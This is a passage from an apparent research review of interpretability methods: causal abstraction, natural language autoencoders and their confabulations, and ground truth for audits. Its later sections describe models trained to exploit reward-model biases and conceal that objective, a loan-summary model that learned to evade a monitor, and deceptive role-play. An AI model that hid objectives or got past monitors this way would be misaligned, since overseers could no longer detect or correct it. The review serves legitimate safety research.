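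The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training, so its score could not be used to tell whether the model had learned anything. A linear map's score rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

A defender of causal abstraction could reasonably take this as support for linear maps, but much of the argument then depends on that restriction. If a network encodes some concepts nonlinearly, as several recent studies suggest, a linear map may miss them, while a more flexible map may appear to find concepts the network doesn't encode. Nobody has a principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. Researchers who use probes faced the same choice years earlier, and control tasks with random labels reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

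### Underspecification and overdetermination

The flexible maps and the XOR network are ambiguous for different reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes *underspecification*, where the method allows so many explanations that several fit the data equally well, from *overdetermination*, where the network actually contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient.

Tiwari and colleagues found a clear case of underspecification when they considered using logistic regression for their truth probe. As they varied the penalty on large weights, training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 SAE features with the largest weights overlapped by only 7% between the weakest and strongest penalties. Many probes fit the data about equally well, so the data did not determine which features a probe would rely on.

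The remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer explanations, for example by requiring linear maps or penalising complexity. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes criteria from the philosophy of science, in response to a case where two research groups gave apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. The criteria include simplicity, success on data not used to form the explanation, and being *hard to vary*, which means that no small edit would improve the balance between fit and complexity. These are good reasons to prefer one explanation to another, but the preferred explanation is then only as credible as the criterion. For example, a linear map is good evidence for a mechanism to the extent that we have other reasons to think the network encodes the variable linearly.

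Restricting the allowed explanations does not solve overdetermination. The XOR network contains both small circuits, so a rule that selected one would leave out a fact about the network. The remedy is to test more interventions. On the input (0, 0), the total is 0. Patching in the value that p has on (0, 1) raises the total to 1 and changes the output from 0 to 1. This refutes the claim that r and s are the whole circuit, because p would make no difference if they were. Patching in r from (1, 0) or s from (0, 1) changes the output in the same way. Only the circuit with all four units is consistent with all three patches.

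This worked because we knew which units to patch. In a large network, a second pathway may operate only on certain inputs, and finding the interventions that would reveal it is an open problem. Until someone finds them, we can report only that either pathway is sufficient and that the evidence does not favour one. Combining several different kinds of evidence can reduce the number of explanations that fit, which is the idea behind construct validation in psychology. Narrowing the question cannot, because any explanation that fits the broader question also fits the narrower one.

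### Asking authors to state their assumptions

Economists expect a paper that claims a causal effect to state the assumptions under which the data would identify that effect. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers should do the same. They object to what they call *validation metric substitution*, in which authors report a good score as support for a causal claim without saying what else must be true for the claim to follow, and they give an example for each of four common methods.

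| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption left untested | Why the evidence does not test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The effect runs through the proposed pathway, and the circuit is complete | A dormant or parallel pathway can produce the effect |
| Steering with an SAE feature | Behaviour changes | The SAE's features are the model's own basic units | Steering shows only that the feature has an influence |
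| Causal abstraction | A high alignment score | The search found a real correspondence | An optimiser can find a spurious one |
| Probing with ablation | Removing the information has an effect, or has none | The information is in one place, and the ablation removes all of it | A null result can mean that the information is spread out |

Lin and Liu would require authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, authors would list their assumptions in a numbered section, give a test or possible refutation for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption were false. For Kevin Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, the list would include the assumption that patching does not activate dormant parallel pathways. Readers would then have known to ask about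 such pathways before Makelov and colleagues demonstrated one.

One coder examined ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. Five used a validation metric in place of an identification argument, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. They again found no such sections, and they counted 19 to 26 papers that used a validation metric in place of an identification argument, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders.

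The larger audit is weak evidence. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which could not have shown whether a paper had such a section, so the zero out of 30 adds almost nothing to the zero out of ten. The coders also disagreed often. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on substitution. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and say that the counts do not estimate how common the problem is in the field.

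Their proposal does not depend on the counts. They also raise a more serious objection, that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate. Requiring authors to say what finding would count against each assumption helps somewhat, since this is hard to do without thinking about the specific experiment.

### When an explanation need not be unique

A pragmatist may ask why this matters. On this view, which has roots in van Fraassen's philosophy of science, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the system, and two explanations that do so equally well are both good. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics use different quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) defends directions found by optimisation on similar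 grounds. In Méloux and colleagues' summary, one of its arguments is that an explanation built on such directions can still be used to predict and manipulate the model's behaviour, whatever route the effect takes.

This is a good reply for many engineering purposes. Someone who wants to make a chatbot more formal needs a direction that reliably does so without damaging anything else, and can test both on the kinds of prompts that users send. It matters little whether the model ordinarily uses that direction. A monitor that flags false reports needs only a score that correlates stably with them, as long as the model and its inputs resemble those in the test. Guo and colleagues' gradients serve this purpose well because they predict the effect of a particular small intervention, and Guo and colleagues don't claim to have found the only mechanism.

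The two formulations of mechanics agree on every prediction, whereas interpretations of a network usually agree only on the tests that researchers have run. For example, the p–q circuit and the r–s circuit give the same answer for every input but predict different results from patching. A pragmatist who intends to intervene on the network therefore has to compare explanations on the kind of intervention they plan to make, and will want much the same evidence as a realist.

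Uniqueness matters most when the aim is to remove an ability or to show that a model lacks one. Someone with a perfect explanation of the XOR network in terms of p and q could delete both units and find that the network still computed XOR. That failure would be obvious, but a similar failure in a language model might not be. If the model had a second pathway for deceptive answers that operated only in unusual situations, disabling the first could eliminate deception from every test the developer ran and leave the second intact.

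## Can a method's own score show that it is accurate?

Checking a method with randomised networks, repeated runs or patching experiments takes extra work, so a method whose own score showed its accuracy would be convenient. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) seem to offer this, because they score each description by how closely the activation rebuilt from it matches the original. The score requires no labelled examples, which researchers lack for most of what a model computes.

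Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the method in May 2026 with a public announcement and a technical paper. The announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The paper is more careful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that the training objective does not require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

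### How an NLA learns to describe activations

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer V receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation h in the place where one token's numbers would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs z. The reconstructor R keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, without access to h or the original text, and outputs a vector R(z). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1 and train both models to minimise the average squared distance, called the reconstruction loss:

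L = E‖h − R(z)‖².

They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average has an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves its reconstruction R(z) closer to the activation h after each batch. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes those with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

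Fresh copies of the target can't begin this way, because the verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token and outputs nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's answer from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the answer. Claude has only the text, so the verbalizer starts by imitating Claude's guesses about what the target might be processing.

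The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. Throughout reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from writing very differently from how it did after the warm start.

### Why the loss does not reward truth

The description z affects the loss only through R(z). No term compares z with the input text or with anything the target model does. A false description therefore scores the same as a true one if both lead the reconstructor to the same vector, and higher if it leads the reconstructor even slightly closer to h.

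Denamganaï proved a general version of this point. Let σ be a reversible relabelling of texts, such as exchanging "dog" and "cat" wherever they occur. Suppose that a new verbalizer writes σ(z) whenever the old one would have written z, and that a new reconstructor R′ undoes the exchange before reading, so that R′(z) = R(σ⁻¹(z)). Then

R′(σ(z)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z),

and the FVE is exactly the same as before. But every reading that used to mention dogs now mentions cats. Since the two NLAs have the same FVE, no FVE, however high, can show which of them we have.

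The loss can also fail to reward true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Describing it as horizontal rules out two of the four possibilities. But the reconstructor must output a single vector of length 1, and right and left average to zero, so its expected squared error is 2 whichever vector it outputs, the same as with no description.

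A method can also score well by quoting the input, without describing what the model has done with it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of each text. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that described the activations of twelve consecutive tokens.

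These arguments show what the loss permits, but training may still produce more accurate descriptions than the loss requires. Both models already use English words in their ordinary senses when training begins, so accurate description may be the easiest way to lower the loss. The starting point seems to matter. In early experiments without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the output of some NLAs degenerate into garbled text even as the FVE increased.

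### What the developers' own tests found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, and scores on all five improved during training. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on one classification task for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on every task, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs with each other and to track their training.

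The comparison between models was less favourable to FVE. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tasks. This may reflect differences between the target models, but anyone who picked the instrument with the highest FVE would have passed over the one that did best on most tasks.

The researchers also checked whether the verbalizer's descriptions carried information in their wording, apart from their meaning. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. FVE dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the descriptions' meaning. But the test can't show that this meaning is correct. If the verbalizer always wrote "mirror" when the text mentioned a compass, a reconstructor that had learned this pattern could decode "miroir" just as well.

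Claude Haiku 4.5 measured accuracy by extracting each description's claims about the input text and checking them. About 64% of the claims about a text's theme were supported, but only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about specific details. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, a description might name a king from the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. Researchers call such claims *confabulations*, meaning fluent statements that are false or have no basis in what they describe.

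Deleting claims one at a time gave the best evidence that the score is related to truth. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. If this difference were large enough to guide training, the share of false claims should have fallen as FVE rose, but it stayed roughly flat. The trends were also noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. A false claim that slightly improves the reconstruction is still rewarded, even if a true one would have helped more on average.

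### Starting from false descriptions

Denamganaï points to a more direct demonstration, in which researchers warm-started an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on false descriptions. They told Claude to identify each text's important features as usual, but then to write something related and untrue. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained a second NLA on ordinary descriptions as a control, and a language model judged which claims were true of the text.

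| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two finished NLAs had nearly equal FVE, although the control's claims were plausible about eleven times as often. Even in the control, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds as FVE rose.

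One possible reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, despite its instructions. The part of a description about the last word contributes most to the reconstruction, and an NLA trained on that part alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a consistent way that the reconstructor learned to decode.

Reinforcement learning removes some kinds of nonsense. In another run, every warm-start description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer dropped this sentence within 100 training steps, presumably because descriptions have a length limit and a constant sentence cannot help the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false claim that varies with the input can help the reconstructor, so training would not remove it for the same reason.

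The experiment used one small model and far less data than the developers used for the same model. The control's claims were also much less accurate than those of the Opus 4.6 NLA. The ratio of eleven may therefore not apply to larger models, but the experiment shows that an NLA can reach a high FVE while almost everything it writes is false.

### Changing one claim at a time

An auditor can also test whether the score depends on a particular claim. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) had a language model change single claims in descriptions from the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, leaving the rest of each description the same. Dingeto called a claim *grounded* if changing it lowered the reconstruction score (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) by more than a set threshold.

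The original descriptions scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised this to 4.2%. Replacing most of the specific claims with false alternatives would therefore barely change the score.

The 2% is a lower bound because the test has low sensitivity. Dingeto ran a related control on topics that the activation was known to encode, and detected them only 28% of the time. If the main test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the real share would still be only 7% to 8%. When a different model did the editing, it often changed more than the intended claim, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were.

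Paraphrasing the descriptions kept 89% of the score, but masking their content words left only 4%. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend on the general subject. Many of the details were probably missing from the activation, since probes also recovered them poorly. The verbalizer invented details to fill the gaps, and the loss did little to discourage this.

Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on stories built from a template. Each story mentions a name, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation before the activity appeared, so it could not contain the activity or the ending. The table shows one description, which scored 0.94.

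| Claim in the description | Fact in the story | Drop in score after changing the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The story is about Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | Forest | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | Bead | 0.00 |

The score depended most on three false claims, including one about an event that the model had not yet reached. The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed what Dingeto calls a *private code*, in which the words "market" and "mirror" carry information between the two models that differs from their ordinary English meaning. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs.

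To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's descriptions. In the parts of the descriptions that contained codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

Private codes may be easier to develop in a setting with fixed templates and a few dozen words. Denamganaï tried a similar swap on released NLAs, with mixed results. An outside reconstructor could use the Qwen NLA's descriptions as well as the NLA's own reconstructor could. For Gemma 3 12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did better, which suggests some private conventions. But both NLAs did poorly in the test with slightly altered accounts of conversations, so an NLA without private codes can still be unreliable about details.

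A description can also be made false fairly easily without losing much of its score. Working with a verbalizer for the small model Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions with false ones. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the false word that best preserved the score lowered it by only 0.022.

### More useful and less accurate

The Claude results suggested that better reconstruction at least does not reduce accuracy. Lek and colleagues found otherwise when they retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. At intervals during training, they had a language model count the claims that the input text contradicted or did not support. They combined this count with a count of writing defects into an index. Over training, the index's correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

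The descriptions became more useful at the same time. A judge who read only the description got better at answering questions about the text, even when a very similar text had a different answer. The NLAs released by Anthropic showed the same combination. The middle column of the table shows how often a judge using the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

| Target model | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
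|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One input text states that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Gellell, and then the full name as Tracy Ellzell. The description correctly indicates that the passage reveals a person's real name, but all three versions of the name are wrong.

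The correlations overstate how firmly the two trends are linked, because almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated. The index also includes bad writing as well as false claims. The judge compared claims only with the text, so it could have counted a correct statement about what the target model predicted next as unsupported. The results still conflict with the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported. The difference may come from the models or the counting method, but neither group found that training made the claims more accurate.

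Changing the objective can weaken the link. Lek and colleagues built a version in which the reconstructor models the range of activations that fit a description, instead of guessing a single one. This version would reward the word "horizontal" in their example with four directions. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, while usefulness stayed about the same. Reconstruction therefore does not require as much confabulation as the standard method produces. But most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the researchers acknowledge that their objective can still reward false wording.

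### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains these results by distinguishing two things a description can do. It can identify an activation, by giving the reconstructor enough information to tell it apart from all the others, and it can describe what the activation does in the model, but reconstruction requires only identification.

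Suppose an NLA generates a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to reconstruct the activation from those two words alone. Deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would then change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. Intervening on the state could distinguish the two claims, because they predict different changes in the model's output.

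Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up. A witness might describe a tall man with a scar who ran out of the bank. The police can pick out a man by his height and scar, but finding him does not show that he was at the bank.

One experiment seems to count against this argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, apparently as a planned rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of its attempts. The words about the plan were therefore connected to something that affects what the model writes.

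Šekrst and Geld reply that descriptive words affect the reconstruction score only through where they move the vector, and that researchers learned about the plan by changing it and watching the output. They are right, so the experiment supports this particular reading but not the score. But they overstate their case when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to the descriptive part. They accept that descriptive words can move the reconstruction, and if the reconstructor processes those words according to their ordinary meanings, accurate ones should tend to move it closer to the original vector.

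Nobody has measured how strong this tendency is for claims about what a model is doing or why. The deletion experiment covered only claims about the input text, because researchers could check those. The result modestly favoured true claims, but it may not extend to a claim that the model is trying to mislead someone.

### An evaluator outside the loop

The verbalizer learns from the reconstructor's errors, and the reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's descriptions. A high FVE therefore shows that the two are consistent with each other, but not that the descriptions are accurate. The same limitation applies to any score computed inside the loop that trained an instrument. Testing accuracy requires an evaluator that the instrument has had no chance to adapt to.

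The right evaluator depends on the claim. A separately trained reconstructor can reveal a private code, but it can't show that the descriptions are true, since it may have learned the same false associations from similar descriptions. The input text can settle claims about the input, but claims about how the model works need an intervention or other independent evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent evidence in their case studies. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. They recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses, and giving more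 weight to broad themes and to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Šekrst and Geld object that independent evidence is hardest to find for the claims auditors most want to check, such as whether a model believes it is being tested.

An evaluator can also lose its independence when a method is trained on its judgments. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 check descriptions against the text and its likely continuations, and rewarded the verbalizer for accurate claims. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vague. A description of an announcement by a university's Korean programme, for instance, shrank to "likely university setting involving students". When they used the reward only in a short phase at the end, the claims became more accurate and the descriptions lost little detail. But Opus 4.8 also graded the finished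 descriptions, so some of the improvement may reflect what Opus 4.8 accepts.

Dingeto found a similar result when rewarding a verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but a separate audit found no more grounded claims than before. The verbalizer had learned to raise its reward by merging and rearranging its sentences.

An NLA can also do better on outside tests than its critics would expect. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions added nothing a stronger reader would have missed. But they did reveal information that Qwen had failed to report.

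Bazzani and Mossing then tracked scores on several tests with known answers over 500 training steps. All the scores improved quickly during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the technique behind a mathematical answer, while the reconstruction reward kept rising. A developer who used the reward to decide when to stop would have trained past the best point for both of these tests.

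## What can serve as ground truth?

Bazzani and Mossing could tell the descriptions had become worse because they knew when each book was written. Nobody knows in the same way what a language model believes or is trying to achieve. Researchers therefore build test cases where they set part of the answer themselves, by planting features in synthetic data, stating a fact in a prompt, or training a trait into a model.

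| Source of the answer | What the researcher knows | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Features planted in synthetic data | Which features each input contains | Real activations combine features in the same way |
| A fact in the prompt | The text of the prompt | The model accepts the fact and represents it in the activation under study |
| A trait trained into a model | The training data, and how the model behaves afterwards | The behaviour has the same internal cause as in a model that acquired it naturally |

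### Planted features

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested SAEs on a model that trains in seconds. Each input x is a list of 32 numbers, one per feature, and each number has a 95% chance of being zero. The model compresses x into eight values and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x̂ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

Bal weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others. The model dropped the ten least important features and kept 22, so planting a feature in the data does not guarantee that the model represents it. Bal could check which features the model represented by reading W, whose columns give each feature's direction in h, but a language model has no such list of feature directions.

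Bal then trained an SAE on h and found the SAE feature whose direction best matched each of the 22 planted features. A common test counts a planted feature as recovered if the cosine similarity is at least 0.90, ignoring sign. The better of two SAEs recovered all 22. But when Bal presented each planted feature alone, two of the matching SAE features were never active in 500 inputs, although their cosine similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998.

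The cause was the geometry of the small model. For example, planted features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions in h. The SAE learned one direction for both, and its encoder lets only positive values through, so the SAE feature responds to planted feature 1 and never to planted feature 8. It would be useless for monitoring planted feature 8 but would still work for steering it, because pushing h against the learned direction raised feature 8 in the output about 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average.

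The paper's headline figure, that up to 77% of recovered features were inactive, is misleading. It refers to 17 of 22 matches in a deliberately poor SAE, and most of the 17 had not passed the cosine test. In a rerun, 18 of that SAE's matches passed, and three of those were inactive. Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Here Bal had to estimate each concept's direction from sample prompts, so a poor match could result from a flaw in either the SAE or the estimate. Only seven concepts passed, even with the threshold lowered to 0.50, and one of the seven had an inactive match.

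Known answers also expose mistakes in the experiment itself. When Bal gave a model 20 dimensions for 20 features, every feature should have had its own dimension, yet at one setting 82% of the features seemed to share dimensions. In a real network, there would have been no known answer to contradict that figure. Here, Bal investigated and found that the model had not trained for long enough.

The main weakness of planted features as ground truth is that the resulting activations may not resemble real ones. Bal's features occur independently of one another, whereas concepts in language form related groups and tend to appear together. Chanin's artificial activations are much larger, and Dingeto's template stories use words, but both still depend on a designer's assumptions about what a network contains. Researchers should check real SAEs for any fault that appears with planted features, but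 how often it appears with planted features is weak evidence of how often it occurs in real SAEs.

### Facts fixed by the prompt

A prompt can supply a known answer for a real language model without any training. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response, and then asks whether it would like to discuss any thought-provoking idea. A verbalizer that reads the later activations should be able to report what the chatbot is about to discuss.

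The researcher knows what the prompt says but has to assume that the activation being tested contains this information, so a low score is ambiguous. When accuracy on one classification task barely improved during NLA training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not tell whether the activation lacked the information, the test was noisy, or the information was hard to put into words. The scores of zero on PersonaQA's made-up names were ambiguous for much the same reason.

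A model's behaviour can remove some doubt about what information the network contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with and without a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The model must have used the formula, so an interpretability reading that mentions a reward for even numbers describes information that was somewhere in the network, though perhaps not at the layer or token under study. The effect changed with the size of the reward and did not seem to occur through the model's public interface, so other researchers would have to confirm the behaviour in their own set-up before using it as a known answer.

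### A model trained to exploit reward-model biases

A prompt cannot give a model a motive that the model hides from the prompt's writer. To study hidden motives, researchers use *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known trait. Samuel Marks and colleagues built the best-known example for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). This model exploits the biases of *reward models*, which score a language model's responses during training in place of human raters.

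Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers first trained it on text that included documents about an invented paper. The paper lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

Three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but they failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper.

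This contrast suggests that the successful SAE was working partly as a search engine. If enough of the SAE's training data is about the Oxford paper, some features will come to represent it. Features are named from the texts that activate them most, and for these features those texts will be the planted documents. When the model adds chocolate to a recipe and such a feature is active, the auditor sees a passage about reward models that favor chocolate. An auditor with the training data could have found the same passage by searching for "chocolate". In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment, agents that could search only the early training data often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the documents almost at once. If a motive developed during training without any text describing it, neither kind of search would turn up a document about it.

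Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text without the planted documents. The SAE did not reliably help their agents, but agents with the NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. Some descriptions named the Oxford study. The result depended on the layer, since descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

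The NLA was less independent of the documents than its training text suggests. It started from the model organism's own weights, which the documents had already shaped, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

### A motive, or a memory of the text?

An agent won the audit if its report established that the model had learned of its biases as a documented phenomenon, for instance by naming the Oxford study. This does not establish the more worrying claim, that the model adds chocolate *because* it expects a reward model to score it highly. A mention of the study could have other explanations. The verbalizer might recognise a chocolate recipe and recall the documents from its own weights, as Li and colleagues' verbalizer did when they taught it facts that the target had never learned. Or the recipe might trigger recall of the documents in the target, even though they did not influence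 what it wrote.

A useful control would be to run the same verbalizer on the original Haiku while it reads the same recipe. If the verbalizer still named the study, the words would have come from the verbalizer.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) provide behavioural evidence that the documents influence the target. They rebuilt the model organism with Llama 3.3 70B and excluded five biases from the training that rewarded the others. The model exploited the excluded biases more often after this training, although it had seen them only in the documents. Before they trained it to conceal its objective, the model also said that reward-model biases explained its habit of giving odds next to percentages, and it cited the Oxford study.

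The knowledge therefore has some effect on what the model does. But the model may not be motivated by a high score, since it could have learned from the documents that AI assistants write this way and be imitating them. One test would be to tell the model that reward models have started to dislike chocolate. A model pursuing a high score should then leave chocolate out, while an imitator would have less reason to. The training method may also matter, because a version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses generalised less well to the excluded biases. Two organisms trained on the same documents and with similar habits could therefore differ in the trait they are supposed to share.

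In an SAE trained without the documents, Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature that was active both on the documents and where the model exploited a bias, a hint of a common mechanism. But they picked it from the 20 most active features knowing what they were looking for, and in the original Llama it responded mainly to technical content such as chemistry. They are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who did not know the answer.

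### Why good labels for deception are scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that uncertainty about motives undermines most tests of deception detectors. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and wants. Observers of an animal can usually guess that it wants food or safety, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. Researchers studying a language model are unsure about both its wants and its beliefs.

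It can be difficult to tell whether a model plans to mislead someone or does so out of habit. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model misleads Alice, but it probably doesn't aim to make her believe anything in particular. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may be exploiting its owner's belief that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A harder case is a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It could have planned this or simply acquired a habit. Changing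 what the monitor's model appears to know and checking whether the summaries adapt would help to show which it was.

Role-play causes a different problem, because a false statement made in character may not be deceptive. In a scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure and described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze. MASK would label the response dishonest, but a novelist who wrote the same scene would not be deceiving anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to send such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers.

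A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini abandon this identity. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini almost always stopped role-playing when told that it could. So when Gemini writes "I am Qwen", the statement is false, but Gemini may believe it.

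The obvious ways around these problems help only partly. Labelling false statements avoids having to establish intent, but researchers still have to know whether the model believed the statement. If a model writes down a plan to mislead someone before it answers, the label is usually clear. But relying on written plans counts any unwritten deception as honesty, and a detector that only recognised words about deceiving would score well. Researchers can also fine-tune a false belief into a model, but the belief does not always take hold. If they then train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check whether it took hold by asking the model.

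Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about finding ground truth for beliefs that affect a model's behavior. For example, a model trained to believe that the user is a particular gender, and not to reveal that belief, still adjusts its answers to fit it. Agents offer similar evidence, since their actions can contradict what they report. In Zhang and colleagues' mailbox task, the log was enough to establish that a report was false, and a developer who only wants a detector for false reports needs no other ground truth. The same detector might well work as a test for scheming, but nobody has a set of confirmed cases of scheming to check it against.

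### The range of a calibration

A calibration holds only over the range in which it was checked. A mercury thermometer calibrated between melting ice and boiling water is useless at −50 degrees Celsius, because mercury freezes at about −39. For interpretability methods, the range includes the models, the kinds of text and the ways in which the trait being measured got into the model.

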